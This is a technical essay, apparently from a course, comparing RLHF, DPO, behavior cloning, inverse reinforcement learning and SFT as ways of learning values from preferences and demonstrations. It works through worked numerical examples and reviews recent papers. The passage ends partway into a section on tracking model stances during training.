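With source-labeled pairs, a preference loss can amount to imitation. Xiao and colleagues make the stronger claim that RLHF imitates the chosen answers even when people have judged the pairs. Their derivation starts from behavior cloning and arrives at RLHF, but one step fails because it makes a replacement that changes what the model learns. With judged pairs, RLHF moves the model toward a distribution computed from the judges' preferences, which can be far from the distribution of the answers they chose.

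### From behavior cloning to RLHF

Xiao and colleagues begin with a policy defined by a score r:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x)

They call this an energy-based policy, after a family of models that turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The policy has the same form as the RLHF optimum with β = 1, but here r is still unknown.

They then fit r by behavior cloning, choosing the scores that bring π_r as close as possible to p, the distribution of the chosen answers. This means minimizing KL(p ‖ π_r). The reference model's probability for the chosen answer doesn't depend on r, so it drops out and leaves the average of

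−r(x, chosen) + log Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

The first term rewards high scores for chosen answers. The second term, the logarithm of Z(x), keeps r from simply raising every score.

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. Xiao and colleagues replace π₀ inside the sum with a distribution that puts half its probability on the chosen answer and half on the rejected one. Only two terms remain, and apart from a constant the loss becomes

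−r(x, chosen) + log[exp(r(x, chosen)) + exp(r(x, rejected))] = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use to train reward models.

The last step is reinforcement learning. Sampling from π_r takes a lot of compute, so developers train an ordinary policy π to match it. They do this by minimizing the KL divergence from π to π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, which is equivalent to maximizing the RLHF objective. Xiao and colleagues call this distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behavior of another. They conclude that when β is 1, the ideal RLHF policy is the distribution of the chosen answers.

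### What the replacement changes

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each half the time, and judges prefer A in 90 percent of comparisons. The developers draw both answers in every pair from the reference model. A quarter of the pairs then contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. A is the chosen answer in all of the A-A pairs and in 90 percent of the mixed ones, so its share of the chosen answers is

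0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

A model that copies the chosen answers gives A 70 percent of the time.

RLHF leads to a different policy than imitating the chosen answers does. To predict that A wins 90 percent of its comparisons with B, a reward model has to score A higher than B by log 9, or about 2.20. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the best policy with β at 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 9 and gives A 90 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 81 and gives A about 99 percent of the time.

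Before the replacement, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. That gap explains why A makes up 70 percent of the chosen answers but only half of the reference model's. After the replacement, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, which explains why A beats B nine times out of ten.

The replacement would work if the pairs were labeled by source and each rejected answer were drawn independently from the reference model. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove that ranking real examples above such samples recovers the right model given enough data, even with one sample per example. But in a judged pair, the rejected answer is the one that lost the comparison, so A makes up 30 percent of the rejected answers instead of 50.

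The conclusion also requires β to be 1. Even if the reward model learned a lead of only 0.85, RLHF with β at 0.1 would still produce A more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### Copying the chosen answer can at most double its probability

The gap between copying and RLHF is widest for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a formula for how often an answer appears among the winners when both candidates come from the same distribution:

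p(y) = 2 · π₀(y) · (average chance that y beats an answer drawn from π₀)

The factor of 2 appears because y can be either answer in the pair. The chance of winning is at most 1, so copying the chosen answers can at most double an answer's probability, however much the judges like it.

Suppose only 1 percent of the reference model's answers to the immigration question are good ones, which address the strongest objection to the model's own position. Judges prefer a good answer to any other 99.3 percent of the time, which means a reward lead of 5. Copying the chosen answers raises the share of good answers to about 2 percent. RLHF raises it to 60 percent with β at 1 and to 99.6 percent with β at 0.5. RLHF isn't limited to doubling the share, because the exponential factor keeps growing as the reward lead increases or β falls.

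The cap is higher when judges choose among more candidates at once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies models that retrain on outputs their users have picked. One example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images per request and lets users enlarge a favorite. If people pick one of K samples, copying their picks multiplies an answer's probability by less than K. In the example with A and B, four candidates would raise A's share of the picks to 83 percent, compared with 70 percent for two.

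Ferbach and colleagues show that as K grows without limit, copying the picks leads to the same policy as RLHF with β at 1. Xiao and colleagues are right that RLHF is imitation in the sense that it imitates the choices of a judge who could compare unlimited samples at once, though real judges usually see two.

Repeating the process also loosens the cap, because the cap applies to each round separately. If the developers train on the chosen answers, draw new pairs from the resulting model, have them judged and train again, A's share rises from 50 percent to 70, 87 and then 96 percent over three rounds. As the number of candidates grows without limit, t rounds of copying approach RLHF with β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, only the highest-reward answers remain. Copying can therefore optimize a preference, as long as someone keeps judging new answers.

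### Direct imitation learning

Xiao and colleagues use their derivation to motivate a new method, direct imitation learning (DIL), which is meant to imitate the chosen answers without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Its stated goal is to minimize KL(π ‖ p). Adding and subtracting log π₀ turns this into the RLHF objective with β at 1 and log(p/π₀) as the reward. Nobody knows p, but statisticians have ways to estimate the ratio of two distributions directly from samples. With one of these, least-squares importance fitting, the loss for a pair is

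−π(chosen | x)/π₀(chosen | x) + ½ [π(rejected | x)/π₀(rejected | x)]²

Training raises the ratio for chosen answers and lowers it for rejected ones, with no β to set. The ratio this procedure is supposed to estimate has the reference model in its denominator, so the squared term should use samples from that model. Xiao and colleagues use the rejected answers instead, because they want to make those less likely and found that this worked well.

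Using rejected answers instead of reference samples in the squared term also changes the result. In the example with A and B, it moves the point of lowest loss from 70 percent for A to 90 percent, the same as RLHF with β at 1. So DIL's ideal policy in this case differs from the distribution it is meant to imitate.

Xiao and colleagues tested DIL on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, using GPT-4's judgments from the UltraFeedback dataset. These are the scores for the larger one, Llama-3-8B, along with those of SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model:

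| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | SimPO | DIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-PRO (professional knowledge) | 31.00 | 31.58 | 31.61 | 32.22 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 46.16 | 47.80 | 48.38 | 48.78 |
| MUSR (multistep reasoning) | 41.27 | 40.48 | 40.08 | 42.75 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 3.70 | 4.53 | 4.23 | 4.68 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 | 48.98 |
| ARC (science questions) | 60.15 | 64.42 | 65.19 | 65.37 |

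DIL had the best score on all six benchmarks here and on four of six with the other model, Mistral-7B. The largest differences were in grade-school mathematics, where DPO and SimPO lowered the model's score but DIL did not. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller fall in the probability of the chosen answers during DIL training.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on imitation, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human judgments and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the chosen answers in the data. GPT-4 preferred DIL's answers 60 percent of the time for summaries and 65 percent for dialogue, compared with 58 and 59 percent for DPO's. If a model reproduced the distribution of the chosen answers, any judge would prefer its answers half the time, whatever the judge's tastes. Part of the margin could come from how they sampled the model's answers, since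 low-randomness sampling favors a model's most probable text. But the results fit the calculation above better than they fit the claim in DIL's name that it imitates the chosen answers.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

RLHF can match a distribution without imitating the chosen answers. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley treat the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The RLHF optimum is then the posterior, the distribution that results from updating the prior on the evidence.

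SFT and RLHF both move a model toward a target distribution, but only SFT's target exists as a set of examples. In the two-answer case with β at 1, RLHF's target gives A 90 percent of the time. That frequency is calculated from the judgments and does not match that of any demonstrator or pool of chosen answers.

Korbak and colleagues argue that matching the target matters more than maximizing reward, and they compare methods that do only one of the two. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty pushes a model toward a few high-scoring texts, and researchers have observed the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and other tasks. Generative distributional control, which uses forward KL to move a model toward a similar kind of target, obtains comparable results without reinforcement learning.

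This view separates choosing a target from reaching it. A developer who wants a model never to curse could define a target that gives cursing texts zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The developer could reach that target without training, by discarding any answer that contains a curse and sampling again. If the resulting model behaves badly, either the target didn't match what people wanted or the method failed to reach it, and these problems need different fixes.

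*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) uses the same division and includes targets that specify frequencies, such as the share of women among the people a model mentions. No single text can satisfy or violate such a target. A developer might, for example, want the model to argue for each side of the immigration question equally often. Comparisons between individual answers would not reveal that preference.

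The Bayesian picture has limits. A posterior normally depends less on the prior as evidence accumulates, but in RLHF a fixed β gives the reference model the same weight after a million comparisons as after a thousand. More comparisons only make the estimate of the reward more precise. Annotators also disagree, which a single reward doesn't capture. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 percent in two RLHF projects.

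Lambert notes in *Q&A 3*, another part of the course on RLHF, that developers often drop the prior by omitting the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. In these cases, they have less reason to fear that the model will exploit errors in a learned reward. Lambert also explains why reinforcement learning is more than SFT with a regularization term. The two updates share much of their algebra, but reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of the model's own below-average answers, which SFT cannot do.

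### Learning the distribution behind the judgments

One can also give the judges themselves a distribution. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that a judge has an implicit preference distribution over answers and picks A over B with probability p(A)/[p(A) + p(B)]. They prove that an ideal reward model recovers this distribution, up to a constant, whichever model produced the pairs, as long as every possible pair can occur. The chosen answers lack this stability. If the reference model gives A 20 percent of the time instead of 50, the judges' preferences stay the same but A's share of the chosen answers falls by more than half:

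| Share of answer A | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Among the chosen answers | 70% | 33% |
| In the judges' preference distribution | 90% | 90% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 90% | 69% |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 99% | 95% |

This is awkward for methods that take the chosen answers as their target. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) aims to match the distribution of preferred answers and calls that distribution the "true human preference," while noting that it reflects a particular annotator's preferences rather than humanity's. When the data are judged pairs, the distribution also depends on which model wrote the candidate answers.

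RLHF's result depends on the reference model too, and Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, object to this. Their 2025 paper, which they later retitled *Beyond RLHF*, starts from an ideal language model T and assumes that judges compare answers according to its probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = T(A | x)^γ / [T(A | x)^γ + T(B | x)^γ]

The parameter γ controls how strongly differences in probability affect the judgments. When γ is 1, this is the rule Dumoulin and colleagues study. The goal of training is to recover T.

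Yun and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing β. If β stays fixed, the reference model always influences the result of RLHF. In the right-hand column of the table, A stays at 69 percent with β at 1, however many comparisons the developers collect. If β shrinks toward zero as data accumulates, A's share approaches 100 percent. Both results differ from the 90 percent that the judges' preferences imply. Yun and colleagues propose adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. With this bonus and no KL penalty, the optimum in the example is 90 percent for both reference models.

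Yun and colleagues propose two other objectives. One resembles DPO without the reference model's terms, and the other trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's predicted preferences. They prove that for all three objectives, the KL divergence from T to the trained model shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, provided that the pairs cover the relevant answers well enough. The entropy version has the best bound because it needs good coverage only for the reward model, which is easier to learn than a full policy. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF often outperforms DPO.

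Yun and colleagues tested their objectives on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 84.0 percent of the time when the model was trained with the entropy bonus, and 82.0 percent with ordinary RLHF. The DPO-like objective reached 59.0 percent, compared with 55.6 percent for DPO. But they put the KL penalty back into every objective, so the experiments show that the modified losses are competitive without testing whether a model should aim for T alone.

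There is reason to doubt the assumption that judges' preferences follow T's probabilities. A text's probability falls with every token, so even an ideal model would usually give a long, careful answer a lower probability than a short, careless one. The assumption then predicts that judges prefer the careless answer. RLHF avoids this problem because the reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities, which already reflect length. The assumption also ties how often T gives an answer to how often judges prefer it. If judges prefer a two-sided answer on immigration to a one-sided answer 70 percent of the time, and these are the only options, T with γ at 1 gives the one-sided answer 30 percent of the time. Some developers might want that variety, but others would conclude from the same judgments that the model should always give the two-sided answer.

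### When DPO and RLHF part ways

The reference model can also outweigh the judges' preferences. Suppose it gives a one-sided answer 95 percent of the time and a two-sided answer 5 percent of the time, while judges prefer the two-sided answer in 90 percent of comparisons. RLHF with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the two-sided answer by 9, which raises its share to 32 percent. The resulting policy is optimal for the RLHF objective but still gives the one-sided answer most of the time.

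Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that in such cases DPO and RLHF no longer optimize the same thing. According to their theorem, the two are equivalent only if every pair in the data satisfies

log[π₀(chosen | x)/π₀(rejected | x)] > −[r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)]/β

This is the condition for the RLHF optimum to give the chosen answer more often than the rejected one. When it fails, they argue, DPO can lower its loss by making the model favor the rejected answer less strongly than the reference model does, even though the model still favors it. The updates also weaken as this shift grows, so training can stall before the model comes to favor the chosen answer.

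According to an appendix to the paper, the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does. Yang and colleagues argue that the methods differ because DPO keeps pushing the chosen and rejected answers apart without end, while RLHF stops at a finite gap. But this difference depends more on the labels than on the reference model. If the data records that judges chose the two-sided answer nine times and the one-sided answer once, the DPO loss with β at 1 is lowest when the two-sided answer has a share of 32 percent, the same as in RLHF. If the data records a single judgment, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap widens, even when the condition holds. The condition is therefore more useful for testing whether the optimum will reverse the reference model's ranking than for testing whether DPO and RLHF agree.

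Yang and colleagues found that 45.5 percent of pairs in an UltraFeedback-based dataset failed the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, which is unsurprising for answers of different lengths. The reward differences divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, that difference means a judge prefers the chosen answer 50.5 percent of the time, so the reward model's scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. A 90 percent preference would shift the log-ratios by 22 instead of 0.20, but about a third of the pairs would still fail if the log-ratios are roughly normal and centered on zero.

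The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards ranking the chosen answer above the rejected one. With the resulting loss, the chosen answer's probability has to rise further relative to the rejected one's before the updates weaken. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6 percent of comparisons and DPO won 28.9 percent.

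To test how much the starting point matters, Yang and colleagues also trained the reference model on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then applied each method to the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0, while CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3. CPO had scored 34.0 when it started from the original model, so its added term reduced the harm from the worse starting point but did not eliminate it. Some of the drop may be due to having fewer pairs left for preference training.

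## How much can examples alone reveal about what someone values?

Judged pairs show which answer someone preferred, whereas demonstrations contain only the answers. But demonstrators usually have reasons for what they write, and a model that learned those reasons could apply them to prompts no demonstrator had seen. Several methods are designed to recover a reward from demonstrations alone, but they all require assumptions about how the demonstrators' values led to their answers, and the demonstrations cannot confirm those assumptions.

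### Two values behind the same answers

Suppose demonstrators answer a thousand disputed policy questions, such as whether to stop immigration, and give two-sided answers to 98 percent of them. They might value neutrality and avoid taking sides in any political dispute. Or they might want to reflect expert opinion, and present two sides because the experts on these questions disagree. The answers fit both values equally well, so another thousand of the same kind wouldn't show which one the demonstrators hold.

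A model that had learned to be neutral would answer differently from one that had learned to follow expert opinion if a user asked whether vaccines cause autism. People argue about this in politics, but researchers agree that the answer is no. The neutral model would present two sides, while the other would say no.

The same problem arises in simulations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent an agent's value system as a set of weights on separate values and try to learn the weights from behavior. In one test case, agents choose routes through a road network modeled on Shanghai's. The values in this case are correlated, which makes it harder to learn how much an agent cares about each one.

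### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that maximizes a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior, and characterized all the rewards for which a given behavior is optimal.

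If each answer counts as a single choice, their condition is simple. A reward r makes the demonstrated answer y* optimal when

r(x, y*) ≥ r(x, y) for every other answer y

A constant reward satisfies all of these inequalities, because someone who is indifferent between all answers makes no mistake by giving any of them. Every reward that ranks y* first also satisfies them, however it ranks the other answers.

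Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which answers are better. Observing the demonstrator behave optimally in enough different environments can remove some of the rest. For a language model, a new environment is a new prompt, such as the vaccine question.

### The maximum-entropy answer

A constant reward fits any behavior because the theory requires only that the behavior be optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL adds an assumption about mistakes by treating demonstrators as noisily rational, meaning they give each answer with probability proportional to exp(r/β). β has the same place in the formula as in RLHF, but here it describes how noisy the demonstrator is. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls the version for sequences of decisions the most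 popular formulation of IRL.

The name comes from an equivalence that Zeng and colleagues describe. If the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable is the same problem as finding the highest-entropy policy whose average features match the demonstrations'.

A constant reward now implies that demonstrators give every answer equally often, so it no longer fits most data. For the demonstration set with a 60/30/10 split on immigration, setting β = 1 makes the reward for the two-sided answer log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the reward for the open-gates answer, which is log 3 (about 1.10) higher than the reward for the closed-gates answer.

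Those numbers depend on β, which the demonstrations don't reveal. At β = 2 both gaps double. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly will give the same answers as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. The numbers also depend on whether the formula includes a reference model π₀, as in RLHF. If it does, the fitted reward is β log(p/π₀) plus a constant. If the reference model already has the 60/30/10 split, this reward is the same for every answer, as if the demonstrators had no preferences.

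The method also cannot separate neutrality from agreement with experts. Suppose each answer scores 1 or 0 for neutrality and 1 or 0 for matching expert opinion, and the reward is w₁ times the first score plus w₂ times the second. On the policy questions, two-sided answers score 1 on both and one-sided answers score 0 on both, so the demonstrations depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂. With β at 1 and two possible answers, a 98 percent rate of two-sided answers implies a sum of about 4. On the vaccine question, the two-sided answer earns w₁ and a plain "no" earns w₂.

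| w₁ (neutrality) | w₂ (expert opinion) | Two-sided on policy questions | Two-sided on vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

Fitting procedures often break such ties by favoring small weights, which would select the middle row. The demonstrations provide no reason to prefer it.

### Which rewards each kind of data can distinguish

In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues compared kinds of data by the rewards that each leaves indistinguishable, even in unlimited amounts. For a single prompt, the ideal cases are easy to work out:

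| Unlimited data | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Answers from a demonstrator who always gives the best one | Which answer is best |
| Comparisons by a judge who never errs | The order of all answers |
| Answers from a noisily rational demonstrator | The gaps between rewards, if β and any reference model are known |
| Comparisons by a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model | The gaps between rewards, measured relative to the judge's noise |

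A demonstrator's occasional mistakes help show how strongly they prefer one answer to another, because they choose the better answer more often when it is better by a wider margin. If they never made mistakes, their choices wouldn't show whether the second-best answer was nearly as good or terrible.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. Suppose an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. The observer can then predict the best choice well by assuming it is the viewer's most recent choice. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the viewer likes each genre, however long the observer watches. If the viewer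 is instead noisily rational and has estimates that converge on the truth, the observer can estimate how much the viewer likes each genre from how often they choose it.

Demonstrations depend on a stronger assumption than comparisons do, although the table makes them look about equally informative. As Zeng and colleagues explain, IRL treats a demonstration as a choice of one answer over every other possible answer, while a comparison is a choice between two. No demonstrator considers every possible answer. Someone who writes a mediocre answer might prefer a better one they didn't think of, and a judge who saw both could choose the better one.

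Developers can also design a comparison to resolve a specific uncertainty. A judge's choice between the two vaccine answers would show which of the two values matters more to the judge. A demonstration on the same prompt would also help, but only if someone thought to request it.

### Separating goals from irrationality

An observer who knew what a demonstrator would write in response to every possible prompt still could not determine the demonstrator's values from those responses alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

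"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns the reward into behavior. The planner includes all of the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behavior and has to work out both parts. But for any behavior and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behavior. For example, the planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behavior.

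Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. They find three absurd explanations that are close to the shortest possible:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.
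- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails perfectly.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behavior and a little extra code. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running the explanation produces the behavior.

A sensible explanation of someone's behavior probably takes more code because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people valued would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias.

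Favoring simple explanations doesn't even separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing every reward and giving the person a planner that reverses them back produces the same behavior and adds only a few characters of code. The possible harm is large, because whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behavior.

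The two-sided answers on immigration, for example, might come from people who value neutrality, or from people who want open borders or closed borders but are afraid of controversy. Copying reproduces the answers in every case, but a model meant to do what the demonstrators want would need to know which explanation is right. The second absurd explanation doesn't help, because a model that maximizes a reward for doing what the demonstrators do is just imitating them.

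### Replies to the theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge some gaps in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Their result therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer.

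A more practical objection is that people infer each other's values all the time, and often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann respond that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. They think a small set of such assumptions, combined with enough data, might be sufficient to infer someone's values.

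Language models could pick up many of these assumptions in pretraining, since people write a great deal about each other's motives and mistakes. Sensible explanations might then be much easier to learn than the theorem suggests. But this doesn't refute the theorem, because trusting what people write about motives is also a normative assumption.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes one explicit assumption, that each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how far their behavior falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can rule out rewards but never add any. If the demonstrators' behavior is varied enough, the ideal behavior is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no demonstrator came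 close to it.

Maximum-entropy IRL can do worse with the same demonstrators, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which its error stays above a fixed level while their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. But their method relies on limits that have to come from outside the demonstrations. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, so the method needs another rule to exclude it.

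### Adversarial imitation

In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which uses a reward to train a policy to match demonstrated behavior. Training alternates between two steps. A network called a discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's output, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce output that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations.

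*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) derives a version for language models. The policy's reward for an answer is the discriminator's log-odds that the answer is a demonstration. With an ideal discriminator, this reward is log(p/π), where p is the distribution of demonstrations and π is the policy. DPO on source-labeled pairs also has a log-ratio as its ideal reward. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the reward equals −KL(π ‖ p), so maximizing it minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the demonstrations, while SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence.

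In the earlier immigration example, the demonstrations split 60/30/10 and the model's answers split 50/45/5, so the rewards are 0.18 for the two-sided answer, −0.41 for the open-gates answer and 0.69 for the closed-gates answer. The rewards approach zero as the model gets closer to the demonstrations. Once it matches them, the discriminator does no better than chance and every answer has a reward of zero, so the final reward contains no information about what the demonstrators valued. SPIN trains a model in a similar way without a separate discriminator.

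Adversarial imitation is attractive mainly because the policy trains on its own output. A robot trained by behavior cloning may drift into situations the demonstrations don't cover and make further mistakes there. A language model can go wrong in the same way after it writes an unusual sentence. Sun and van der Schaar point out that language models are well suited to training on their own output, because generating text requires no human feedback and each new token is just added to the text so far. But they note that adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of computation.

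It's unclear how much language models gain from this practice. Zeng and colleagues cite a result that the losses from behavior cloning can grow with the square of a task's length. They also cite newer work in which behavior cloning's guarantees don't get worse on longer tasks if training exactly minimizes the training loss.

### Learning a reward model from demonstrations

Zeng and colleagues apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models. They look for the reward r whose best policy, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, makes the demonstrations most probable. In practice, they train a reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's current answers, train the policy on that reward with reinforcement learning, and repeat. This resembles RLHF, except that the demonstration is always labeled as the better answer in each pair, and they update the reward model as the policy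 changes.

The method can be described as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward. In the ideal case, this constraint excludes nothing, because any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π₀) as long as the reference model π₀ gives some probability to every answer that π gives. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, the method therefore learns to give each answer as often as the demonstrations do, just as SFT does. Any advantage over SFT has to come from how real networks generalize and from training that stops short of the ideal.

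Zeng and colleagues found an advantage with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using as demonstrations the same UltraChat dataset the model had already been through SFT on. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions, the model's score rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. With SPIN, it reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

The reward model was more accurate than SPIN's implicit reward and the SFT model's log-probabilities on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. This suggests that source labels can teach a reward model something about quality that applies to other pairs. However, the log-probabilities are a weak baseline because they favor short answers.

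In 2024, Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues developed a way to use IRL on a fixed set of demonstrations without generating new answers. According to Zeng and colleagues, they found that IRL kept a model's answers varied while maximizing its performance on the task.

A separate reward model can also learn from both demonstrations and judged pairs. When Zeng and colleagues trained one this way, its average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.63 percent, compared with 71.15 percent for judged pairs alone. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.22 to 76.75 percent, but accuracy on safety barely changed, from 63.69 to 63.98 percent. The demonstrations apparently helped the model identify competent reasoning more than they helped it identify which requests should be refused, perhaps because UltraChat contains few examples of refusals.

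If every demonstration is about a disputed policy, the reward model's scores for the two vaccine answers still depend on how the network happens to generalize. Reinforcement learning can then amplify the difference between the scores. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.5 multiplies the higher-scoring answer's odds by about 148.

### Does SFT already learn a reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT learns an implicit reward in the same way as DPO. They start from an objective that adds a distance between the policy and the demonstrations to β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The distance can be any f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL.

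One can calculate an f-divergence by finding the function that best separates the two distributions. Wang and colleagues treat that function, with its sign reversed, as a reward. The objective then becomes a search over rewards, and it contains the RLHF problem, whose solution is already known. They choose total variation as the f-divergence, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They then replace the reward with β log(π/π₀) and terms that they treat as constant. This leaves the average of β log π over the demonstrations, and maximizing that average is SFT.

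The replacement breaks a condition of the proof, because total variation allows only rewards between −½ and ½, while β log(π/π₀) can be any number. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference model has a 50/30/20 split and the demonstrators have a 20/60/20 split. With β at 1, the best policy for the original objective has a split of about 30/50/20, because the KL penalty keeps it closer to the reference model. SFT leads to 20/60/20. Dropping the limit on rewards is equivalent to replacing total variation with a distance that is infinite unless the two distributions match exactly. The derivation therefore ends at imitation because no other policy gives the new objective a finite value.

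A weaker version of the claim is true. After SFT, the model π is the best policy for the reward β log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the model before training, but this would also be true after training on random text. If SFT matches the distribution of the examples, p, exactly, the reward becomes β log(p/π₀), which indicates whether a text came from the examples' source or from the original model. DPO learns this same reward from pairs labeled by source, whereas from pairs labeled by judges it learns an estimate of the judges' preferences.

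Wang and colleagues also recommend a lower learning rate for SFT, because in their derivation SFT has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores after SFT and DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 for Mistral-7B and from 17.3 to 19.4 for Llama-3-8B. The results are useful, but they fit any theory in which SFT can overwrite something valuable in the original model.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether SFT and DPO teach the same thing. Wang and colleagues split the data for each method into four parts and alternated between the two. These are the length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

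| Round | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 8.11 |
| 2 | 4.63 | 11.94 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 13.30 |
| 4 | 5.13 | 5.02 |

Each return to SFT erased the gains from DPO, and the last round of DPO did not restore them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. The implicit rewards may have the same mathematical form, but SFT moved the model toward the demonstrators' usual answers and DPO moved it toward the answers that judges preferred. The two datasets also had different prompts and answers, which could explain part of the conflict.

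## At which stage of training are a model's values set?

Models learn many of their stances during SFT, often early. Preference training with common datasets tends to change those stances less, probably in large part because the two answers in a typical pair take similar positions. When researchers build pairs whose answers take opposite sides, preference training can overturn stances learned during SFT. Most of the evidence comes from small open models and from stances on political and social questions, which are only part of a model's values.

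### Following a stance through training

Bhatia and colleagues measured models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. They took their questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts written by people in 75 countries. They rewrote the prompts as questions, discarded those that allowed only one view, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty.

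The researchers sampled five answers to each of the 550 questions at each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance. A stance's drift over a training stage is the change in its average probability. For example, if neutrality goes from 30 to 50 percent, its drift is 20 percentage points.

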